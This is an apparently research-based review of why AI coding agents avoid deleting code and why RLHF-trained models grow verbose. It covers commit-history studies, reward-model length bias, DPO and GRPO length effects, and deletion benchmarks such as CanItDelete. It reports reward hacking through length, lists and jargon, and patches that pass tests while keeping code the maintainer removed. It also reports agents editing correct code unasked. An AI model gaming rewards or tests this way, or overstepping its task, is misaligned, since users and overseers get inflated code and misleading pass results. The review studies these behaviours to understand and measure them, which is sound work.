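*SlopCodeBench* measures how economically an agent writes code, but neither of its measures shows whether the program needed that code. If an agent adds a tidy export function that nobody requested, the function matches no rule and duplicates nothing, and verbosity falls because the program now has more lines. In the shop example, the useless condition would add one to the complexity of a short function and leave both scores almost unchanged.

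Erosion also predicted results at the next checkpoint poorly, and less well than the number of lines of code did. Erosion's correlation was −0.02 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.17 with its cost, while the correlations for lines of code were −0.21 and 0.50. The correlations for lines of code are probably stronger partly because later checkpoints are both longer and harder.

### The history of whole codebases

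Commit histories show what code people merged, after any review. The largest recent analysis comes from GitClear, which sells code analytics and so benefits if managers worry about code quality. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear and its partner GitKraken examined 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplicated blocks of five or more lines were up 81% from before AI tools, and code that hides errors instead of fixing their cause was up 47%. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of refactoring and reuse, was down 70%.

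GitClear's measure of "legacy refactoring" is the most relevant to deletion. It covers changes that update or remove code nobody has touched for more than 12 months, and it has fallen by 74% since 2023. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that the pattern went beyond duplication to "not tending to legacy code". He also said that duplication had risen less in the latest data.

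Refactoring can fall as a share of code changes even if a team does just as much of it. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarizes an earlier analysis in which moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025. Suppose a team changes 100 lines a day and 25 of them are moves. If an AI tool lets the team add 150 more lines a day, moves drop to 25 in 250, or 10%, although the team refactors as much as before. The same caution applies to the 2026 figures if they are also shares. The caution doesn't apply to copying, which rose from 8% to 18% in the earlier analysis. In the example, copied lines would rise from 8 a day to 45.

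The trend also cannot show that AI was the cause. AI-assisted commits make up only about a quarter of the total in the 2026 data, and the people who use AI most are not typical. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) describes how they differ from other developers, including in seniority. GitClear found that heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much code that was soon rewritten, but cautions that the productivity gap partly reflects who uses AI. Orlanski and colleagues' human repositories show a much weaker trend. Among the 321 with enough commits before and after January 2024, the median increase was 0.002 for verbosity and 0.014 for erosion.

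#### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, come closer to isolating the cause. They studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Projects that use Cursor often store a configuration file for it in the repository, and the first commit of that file gives an approximate adoption date. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects in the same programming languages with similar recent activity but no such file.

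The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in projects that adopted Cursor with changes in projects that didn't. In an invented example, total complexity rises from 100 to 120 in the comparison projects and from 100 to 170 in the Cursor projects. The method assumes that the Cursor projects would also have reached 120 without Cursor, so the estimated effect is 170 / 120, an increase of 42%. This assumption can't be tested directly, but it is more plausible if the two groups had parallel trends before adoption, and a statistical check found no significant difference between those trends.

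After projects adopted Cursor, code complexity rose by an estimated 41.6%, and warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30.3%. Both increases lasted, but the gain in speed did not. The number of lines added jumped in the first month and was back to normal after two. The study uses added lines as a measure of productivity, which is awkward for anyone trying to reduce them. The effects on complexity and warnings were stronger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor file also wrote at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause.

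The 41.6% increase is in the complexity of the whole codebase, which rises as a project grows. In a second model that followed changes in codebase size more closely, the effect on complexity was 9%, and the effect on warnings disappeared. So most of the increase seems to come from larger programs, and a smaller part from code that is more complicated for its size. The study can't show whether the growth was feature bloat, because it has no record of which features the projects needed.

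The estimated increase in duplication was 7% and not statistically significant, which seems to conflict with GitClear's 81%. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. GitClear counts repeated blocks of five lines, while the software that He and colleagues used usually requires at least 10 consecutive statements or 100 tokens. An agent that often copies six lines would raise GitClear's figure but not theirs.

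The configuration file shows only that someone set up Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the estimate compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company with mandatory code review might see less damage. The models Cursor used then are also long out of date.

### Measuring an agent in one's own repository

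A team can compare two agents, or two sets of instructions, by building a small version of the patch test from its own merged changes. Thirty to fifty are enough to start with, if they include several in which the maintainer mainly deleted code. For each change, the team restores the repository to its earlier state, gives the agent the original request, and discards patches that fail the tests. For the remaining patches, it records lines added, lines deleted and new files separately, next to the same counts for the developer's patch.

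Someone who knows the code should then read the patches with the largest differences in either direction. Unlike the judges in the SWE-bench annotation, that reader must be free to decide that the extra code is useful, or that the maintainer's patch was the bloated one.

For a codebase already in use, the simplest monthly record is total lines of code, duplicated lines, and lines more than a year old that people or agents removed. These should be counts rather than percentages, because percentages shift whenever the amount of new code changes. Growth alone isn't evidence of bloat if the product gained features customers wanted, so the record should also list what the team shipped that month.

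## How training rewards longer answers

Many models are wordy because of how developers train them after pretraining. RLHF can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Two newer training methods can also lengthen answers because of how their formulas sum or average over tokens. The evidence that RLHF amplified the preference for length is strong for older, smaller models, but several recent reward models favor shorter answers on at least one task.

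### How a slight preference grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length at every stage of RLHF, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people judged pairs of long answers to open questions. In Stack, answers came from technical forums, and the one with more upvotes counted as better. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

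| Preference data | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation between length and reward | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

Only the WebGPT figure comes from people comparing answers side by side, and at 55.7% it is close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, length and reward had a correlation of 0.72.

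Developers train a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will choose:

```
P(rater prefers answer 1) = logistic(r1 − r2)
```

If raters choose the longer answer 55.7% of the time and the reward model can use only length to predict their choices, it should score the longer answer 0.23 points higher, since logistic(0.23) is about 0.557. In practice, the reward models relied on length much more heavily. Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair through training and found that the reward model's confidence stayed low on most of them. The pairs it learned to predict with high confidence were mainly those in which raters had chosen the longer answer, and nearly all of its confident errors favored the longer answer. Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often didn't reliably solve the problem. On RLCD, the correlation between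 length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

Optimization then exaggerates whatever the reward model favors. RLHF maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for a model that does this perfectly:

```
P(answer) is proportional to P_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)
```

Here P_start is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a short answer and a long one, and the long one scores 0.23 points higher. With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the ideal trained model would favor the long answer by exp(0.23 / 0.04), or about 300 to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how raters who favor the longer answer 56 to 44 can produce a model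 that almost always writes it.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much RLHF had improved answers apart from lengthening them by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing scores within each group. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers scored barely higher than equally long answers from the starting model, so the last column of the table shows only 2%. That figure is unreliable because few answers from the two models were of similar length. In a second run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share was 15%. Stack probably has the highest share because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

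Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat verbosity as a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. They argue that surface features such as length are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning, so training pushes models toward those features.

### A reward for length alone

In the best-known experiment in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

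```
reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |
```

For WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens. An answer of 78 tokens earned a reward of 1 − |0.5 − 1| = 0.5, and any answer of exactly 156 tokens earned the full reward of 1, even if it was wrong. LLM judges then compared the resulting model's answers with the starting model's.

| Preference data | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after training on length alone |
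|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

So a reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of the apparent gain from RLHF. Some of that gain may not reflect better answers, since the judges may have favored longer ones. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, goes too far in concluding from it that length "is most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting". Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and picked the longest. On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training must have changed something besides length.

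The researchers hypothesize that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the easiest way to reach the target length was to write more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but the win rate fell to 53%. On RLCD it fell from 64% to 51%, although on Stack it hardly changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the reward models of the time than against RLHF itself. Those models did no better overall than a length formula.

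### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models can also favor surface features other than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used a language model to prepare two versions of an answer to each, one of which exaggerated the feature. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges with the majority vote of three people.

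The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. People mostly liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. One vague answer was "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The more specific alternative explained that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

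Across the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36).

The preference data used to train all four reward models may partly explain this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from that data. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The preference for jargon is slight, like the 55.7% preference for longer answers in WebGPT, but a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference.

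The 60.1% figure for wordier answers is hard to interpret because some of the longer versions added information as well as words. In one example, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds suitable kinds of exercise, a daily duration and the name of a stress hormone. Some readers would want those details, so a model that prefers the longer version isn't necessarily making a mistake. Hu and colleagues' distinction between length and information applies here too.

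Reward models can also favor jargon and lists, so if a developer corrects only for length, the language model can still score well by writing short answers full of technical terms and bullet points. These answers may be harder to read than the long ones.

### Reward models that prefer the concise answer

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select preference data to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this worked in five openly available reward models (*One Bias After Another*, 2026). They used grade-school math problems because a correct solution can be short or long.

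The researchers had a small Llama model write three answers to each problem: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model with no length bias should do equally well whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

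| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa scored 83.7%, one of the highest numbers in the table, because the longer answer in that test was always the correct one. When the two answers were about equally long, it did no better than chance, so the 83.7% doesn't show that it can recognize a correct solution.

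The four newer models picked the correct answer more reliably when it was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct answer was verbose, so on many problems it must have scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove the bias toward long answers can introduce a bias toward short ones. However, a small model wrote the verbose versions and may have added mistakes or clumsy explanations that deserved a lower score, which may explain some of the drop.

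The bias was much weaker when answer length varied naturally. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model score 64 answers to the same math problem. For all four newer models, the correlation between length and reward was within about 0.03 of zero, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa.

The effect of length also depended on the task. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized verbose math solutions but gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on the general instructions from AlpacaEval, with a correlation of 0.13. Passing a test on one kind of question therefore doesn't show that a reward model is neutral about length on another. Developers can check this better by scoring concise and padded versions of correct answers to their own prompts, with wrong answers of both lengths for comparison.

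These results weaken the case that current models are wordy because their reward models favor length. They don't rule out that explanation, because the reward models behind the leading commercial systems are not public.

### Why direct preference optimization can favor length

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. It gives each answer a score based on how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

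```
score(answer) = β × sum over all tokens of log( P_new(token) / P_start(token) )

loss = −log logistic( score(preferred answer) − score(rejected answer) )
```

P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to a token, and β sets the scale. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score and reducing the rejected answer's.

The score is a sum over tokens, so more tokens can contribute to it in a longer answer. Suppose training makes every token of the preferred answer 1% more likely and every token of the rejected answer 1% less likely. Ignoring β, each token then adds or subtracts about 0.01. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their sums are +3 and −1, so three quarters of the gap comes from making the long answer more likely. If the lengths are swapped, the sums are +1 and −3, and three quarters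 comes from making the long answer less likely.

These effects would roughly cancel out if long and short answers won equally often, but when longer answers win more often, training makes long answers more likely overall. Raheja and Pochhi reach the same conclusion from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model. DPO therefore exaggerates a length bias that is already in the data, but summing over tokens does not create one by itself. A plain sum of log probabilities would favor short answers, because every additional token makes a text less probable, but DPO measures change from the starting model. Some later methods, discussed with the other training methods, divide the score by the number of tokens.

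### How GRPO weakens the penalty for long wrong answers

When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct, a common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

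weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer
```

A positive weight makes the tokens in an answer more likely in future, and a negative weight makes them less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers, of which two are correct and earn 1 and two are wrong and earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. Dividing by length gives these weights:

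| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

The total penalty for a wrong answer is −1 whatever its length, so each token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 100-token answer gets. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. It also encourages short correct answers more strongly than long ones, so the overall effect on length depends on how often the model is wrong.

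Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this problem while studying why reasoning models write more as training continues, a trend many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. They trained a small Qwen model on competition math, once with ordinary GRPO and once with a version that didn't divide by the answer's length or the standard deviation. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. The modified version restrained this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the evaluation benchmarks, without making the model worse at math.

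Answers grew longer under both versions while the reward was rising, so the formula doesn't account for all of the growth. The modified version also dropped two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

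Later studies disagree about how much the division matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs using both correct and incorrect answers than using only correct ones, as the mechanism predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is usually small because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. It describes the problem as more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies one correction to a whole answer instead of a separate one to each token.

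The GRPO studies count all the text a model generates, including reasoning that many products hide from the user, which matters when comparing trends. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that average output on benchmark questions grows about fivefold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold for others. YapBench found only a weak link between release date and excess length in visible answers. Both can be true if most of the growth is in the reasoning, or in answers to harder questions than those in YapBench.

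Long reasoning may still make the visible answer longer, for example if the model repeats its steps in the reply. But none of these experiments compared the length of a model's reasoning with the size of the patch it produced, so the GRPO results are not evidence that reasoning causes feature bloat.

### Do models write more when they are unsure?

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) offers a different explanation, that models write more when they are unsure of the answer. It calls this verbosity compensation. The study sorted wordy responses into five types and tested 14 models on five datasets. All the models frequently gave wordy responses, and the study concludes that this is very likely connected to uncertainty.

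A connection between uncertainty and length is hard to interpret, because difficult questions make a model less certain and may also require a longer explanation. It is also hard to distinguish from the GRPO mechanism, since both predict that wrong answers will be longer than correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that pattern in a small Qwen model during GRPO training, but the pattern alone doesn't identify the cause.

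Measurements from before and after training are more informative. *R²PO* (2026) gives average lengths on 100 grade-school math problems:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 212 tokens | 281 tokens |
| After 100 steps of GRPO | 212 tokens | 295 tokens |

Wrong answers were already about 70 tokens longer than correct ones in the base model, before the GRPO training to which the study attributes their length. GRPO added only 14 tokens to the gap, which could be chance with so few problems. Uncertainty or problem difficulty explains more of the gap here than early GRPO training does, although a longer run might have added more.

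Reward models might also make an unsure model wordier by penalizing brief admissions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the five reward models chose the correct answer over a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Training with such a reward model would discourage the reply "I'm not sure", and the language model might give a longer, more confident answer instead. This last step is speculation because the experiment did not train a language model.

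Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because models also add text to answers they almost certainly know, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on YapBench's easy factual questions. The explanation fits GPT-5 better, because it answered those questions briefly but was wordy in reply to prompts such as "42", where it had to guess what the user wanted.

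## Why models add code where a change calls for removal

A preference for long answers may explain wordy prose, but it doesn't explain deletion avoidance, as when the model kept the line in the shop example. The term comes from *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which also provides most of the evidence for the behavior. The term describes what ends up in the patch, not a motive.

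### How many of the developer's deletions models make

Their main measure is deletion recall:

```
deletion recall = lines that both the developer and the model deleted
                  / lines that the developer deleted
```

Suppose a maintainer fixes a bug by deleting lines 40, 41, 42 and 58 of a file, and a model fixes it by deleting lines 58 and 70. The model made one of the maintainer's four deletions, so its recall is 25%. A deletion matches only if it removes the same line from the same file. Lines that the developer rewrote count as deletions because the old version disappears, but lines moved within a function do not. A team that computes recall for its own agent should ignore changes in indentation, because otherwise putting a condition around a line, which indents it, would count as deleting it.

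Ebrahimi and colleagues compared patches by five models from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' own changes. All five models had run in the same agent software, so differences between tools can't explain the results. On the 197 tasks with deletions that every model solved, the average patch kept between 28% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 35% (Kimi K2) of the code the developer had deleted. On the 57 that every model failed, it kept between 70% and 80%.

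On the solved tasks, each model's median recall was 100%, so in at least half of them it removed everything the developer had removed. The models did worse on larger deletions. When every deleted line counts equally, rather than every task, they removed only 45–52% of the lines the developer had removed.

The models usually found the right file, editing it for more than 92% of the deleted lines. They edited the correct function, class or module for 68–74%. The further drop to 45–52% happened in places the models were already changing.

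A model can also have low recall because it deleted different lines than the developer did, as in the example with line 70. Precision, the share of the model's deletions that the developer also made, was 66–74% on the solved tasks, about the same as recall. If the models had simply deleted less than the developers, precision would normally be well above recall, so deleting different lines probably explains part of the gap.

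Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model sort 2,358 patches by what models wrote instead, quoting lines from each patch to support its label. Of the 1,703 patches that passed their tests, 29% kept the logic that the developer had removed and put a condition or bypass around it, a pattern the researchers call Guard-and-Go.

In the shop example the old code can never run again, but this was true of only 10 of the 550 Guard-and-Go patches that the researchers could assign to a specific type. In the most common type, with 221 patches, the new condition catches the reported case and the old code still handles every other input.

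Patch size is a poor way to detect the pattern. GLM-4.6's passing Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developer's 98% of the time, but Opus 4.5's were larger only 33% of the time. (Agents also produce surplus code through leftover edits, which *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) detects by undoing each part of a patch, a method that belongs with the review steps.)

### Tests that check for removal

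Ordinary tests accept the useless condition in the shop example because they check only the program's results. A test can read the source instead. For the shop, it might look like this:

```python
import inspect

def test_second_discount_is_gone():
    assert "total * 0.9" not in inspect.getsource(checkout)
```

This test fails on the original function and on the model's version with the condition, and passes once the line is gone. It checks only `checkout`, because the same text might be legitimate in another function. The agent shouldn't see the test, because writing `total *= 0.9` instead would get around it.

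Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote similar checks for 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. They confirmed that each check failed on the old code and passed on the developer's version. Then they had four newer models attempt the tasks and scored each model's patches with and without the checks.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the removal check |
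|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 |
| All four | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 (41.9%) |

A third of the patches that looked correct kept code that the maintainer had removed. That share would be lower on the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers chose tasks with many deletions and left out those where an existing test already covered the deletion. Keeping the code doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so someone still has to judge whether it matters.

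### CanItDelete

A model might miss a needed deletion in an ordinary bug fix for many reasons, because the fix mixes deletion with other work and the bug report seldom asks for a deletion. CanItDelete, a benchmark from the same study, rules out several of these reasons. Each of its 200 tasks comes from a real commit in which a developer only deleted lines from a file. The model gets the whole file and a short request such as "Remove the legacy export option and its helpers" (an invented example). It doesn't have to search other files or write new code.

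Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked more than 74,000 such edits by the length of the file, the number of deleted lines and the number of separate places where lines were deleted. They kept the hardest 200 as tasks, with at most one file from any commit. A typical task is to remove 34 lines from four places in a file of about 1,550 lines. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fail to remove a single function.

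A program grades the result. The model succeeds if the target is completely gone and the rest of the code is intact. Commenting out or disabling the old code counts as a failure.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 12 models, with 79% of tasks correct, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74%. Qwen3-30B came last with 18%. For ten of the models, most failures left in place some of the code that should have been removed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two exceptions, removed the whole target in 32 of its 52 failures but damaged something else, usually by deleting too much. The older GPT-4.1 more often deleted too little, with 114 incomplete deletions and only 14 complete ones that damaged something else.

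#### Four levels of help

Ebrahimi and colleagues then gave five models the same tasks with increasing amounts of help. At each level, the model kept all the help from the levels before it:

1. The ordinary request.
2. An instruction to remove the code completely, without conditions, disabled branches, replacement code or other workarounds.
3. The names of the functions or regions that contain code to remove.
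4. The exact lines to remove, with an instruction to keep everything else.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed correctly. Opus 4.8's figures cover 173 tasks because technical failures made some of its responses unusable.

| Model | Ordinary request | Told to delete, no workarounds | Regions named | Exact lines given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
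| GLM-5.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 87.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 56.5 |

Telling the models plainly to delete code changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction, or five tasks out of 200. Naming the regions helped GLM-5.2 somewhat but made little difference for the others. Only giving the exact lines helped every model. It nearly eliminated incomplete deletions for all but Qwen3-235B, which still left behind code it should have deleted in 17.5% of tasks.

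Models sometimes changed too much even when given the exact lines. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the whole target but damaged other code in 16.5% of tasks, about as often as with the ordinary request. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 20.5% with the ordinary request to 26% with the exact lines, so some of its incomplete deletions had become excessive ones. Opus 4.8 made this mistake in only three tasks.

### A habit that people have too

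People often overlook removal as well. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, reports eight experiments on problems that people could solve by adding or removing something. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes one with a small Lego structure, whose roof rested on a single block above a wide pillar. Participants had to make the roof stable, and the simplest solution was to remove the block so that the roof sat on the pillar. The researchers told one group that each added piece would cost 10 cents, and 40 of its 98 members removed the block. They told a second group the same thing but also mentioned that removing pieces was free, and 60 of its 99 members removed the block.

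Adams and colleagues concluded that people mostly fail to think of removal, rather than considering and rejecting it. Critics questioned how general this is. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, point out that Adams and colleagues' instructions mentioned adding but not removing. A Lego figure also stood in front of the structure, which may have drawn attention to the side where people could only add. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* repeated two of the experiments with mixed results. Adults added and subtracted about equally often on a puzzle about making a grid symmetrical.

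If models have a similar habit, mentioning removal should make them delete more. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recent models. It took code that maintainers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it broke tests that had been passing. Agents had to clean up the obsolete code without damaging the current version. On 40 of the tasks, three models were also given instructions that did not ask for cleanup, and they deleted 28 to 37 percentage points less of the obsolete code.

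In CanItDelete, by contrast, telling the model to delete had almost no effect, but the ordinary request there already names the code to remove, so the extra instruction only adds emphasis. Together, the two results suggest that asking for removal makes a large difference, but that asking more firmly has almost no further effect.

The effect of asking resembles the Lego result, but the resemblance doesn't show that models and people overlook removal for the same reason. An agent asked only to repair broken behavior has less reason to clean up, and may just be following the instruction. Failing to think of removal also can't explain the mistakes in CanItDelete, where removal is the whole task.

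### Addition in English and on toy tasks

Models could have learned a preference for adding from their training text. *More is better* (Winter, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) found that words such as "add" and "more" are more frequent in English than "subtract" and "less", and have more positive connotations. "Improve" is also closer in meaning to "add" than to "subtract", according to *English language pushes everyone*, a University of Birmingham press release about the study. A request to improve a program may therefore suggest adding to it before anyone has looked at the code. Winter and colleagues found the same bias toward addition in GPT-3, an early language model.

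Unlike word statistics, an experiment can show that the wording of a request changes what a model does. In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to revise a summary of a newspaper article. GPT-4 made the summary longer 76% of the time when told to "edit" it and 96% of the time when told to "improve" it. The same change of verb had no reliable effect on a task about making a pattern symmetrical.

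The study's broader aim was to compare models with people. In its first part, 588 people and 680 runs of GPT-4 each did one of the two tasks. In the pattern task, the solver had to make a four-by-four grid, with an X in some squares, symmetrical by filling or emptying as few squares as possible. People chose an additive solution 57% of the time and GPT-4 71%. In the second part, with 751 people and 1,080 runs of GPT-4o, people chose one 54% of the time and GPT-4o 96%.

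The researchers also varied how much effort each solution took. In the second part, people added squares 69% of the time when adding and removing took equal effort, but only 40% of the time when removing was easier. GPT-4o added squares about 96% of the time in both cases. So the effort required changed people's preference for adding, but hardly affected the model's choice on this task.

The first part is weak evidence about how a model chooses between good solutions, because only 8 of GPT-4's 340 grid answers were correct. GPT-4o did better when it drew the finished grid, and 95% of its correct drawings were additive, compared with 47% of people's correct answers. So Uhler and colleagues have a real difference to explain, at least for that model and task.

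In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) tested models on even simpler problems. They asked models to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, which gives "abba" or "bb". Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "abba" every time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so about 98% of the time. "Abba" is a far more familiar string than "bb", which may partly explain this. In another task, the models had to make two Lego towers of five and four bricks the same height. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick to the shorter tower, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one from the taller tower 98% of the time.

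The Llama result is evidence against the claim that language models always prefer to add. The preference can be strong in either direction, depending on the model and the puzzle. All the models in these experiments are also old, and none of the tasks involved code. Adding was a good answer in most of the puzzles, but it is always wrong in CanItDelete.

A learned preference for addition may well contribute to Guard-and-Go patches, because a bug report usually leaves the choice of fix to the model. The preference explains less about CanItDelete, because if it were the main cause there, a direct instruction to delete code and avoid workarounds should have helped.

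### A bias toward acting

Coding agents also change code when nothing needs changing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after the developer's fix had been applied. The agents should have left the program alone, though they could add tests or comments. Five models still changed the program in 35–65% of cases.

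Of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the code unnecessarily, 87% included a change to code unrelated to the report, and 47% included an edit that made no difference to what the program did. Checking more carefully would have prevented some of this, since runs that left the code alone were twice as likely to have looked at the project's history. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of correct decisions only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which could be chance.

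An agent may edit code even after recognizing that the bug is already fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce a bug and then fix it. The agent acknowledged the existing fix in about 80% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the instructions added that, if the bug was missing, it should say so and change nothing, the agent recognized the fix about as often as before but left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. The added instruction seems to have worked mainly by making "no change" an acceptable result.

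The same sentence also reduced necessary edits when the earlier fix was incomplete. In those tasks the agent should always have edited the code, but Sonnet 4.6 did so only 29% of the time with the plain bug report, and 19% when the added sentence permitted it to make no changes.

The researchers suspect that the bias comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change, though they did not train a model to test this. The bias explains why an agent edits code that is already correct, and it may contribute to excessive deletion in CanItDelete. It can't by itself explain why agents prefer adding a condition to deleting a line, because deleting a line is also an action.

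*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The study examined 530 repairs that worked but changed far more of a nearly correct function than necessary. Among other changes, models wrapped functions in defensive checks or replaced the way data moved through them. The researchers interpret this as models behaving as if their task was to deliver robust code, when it was to restore what the original programmer had intended. On that reading, adding a condition would seem safer than deleting code. However, the study describes what the patches contain and does not test this explanation against others.

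### Tests that accept either patch

A training reward for passing tests is usually the same whether a model keeps obsolete code or deletes it. On the 34 tasks with added checks, 29 patches passed the original tests even though they kept the code the developer had removed.

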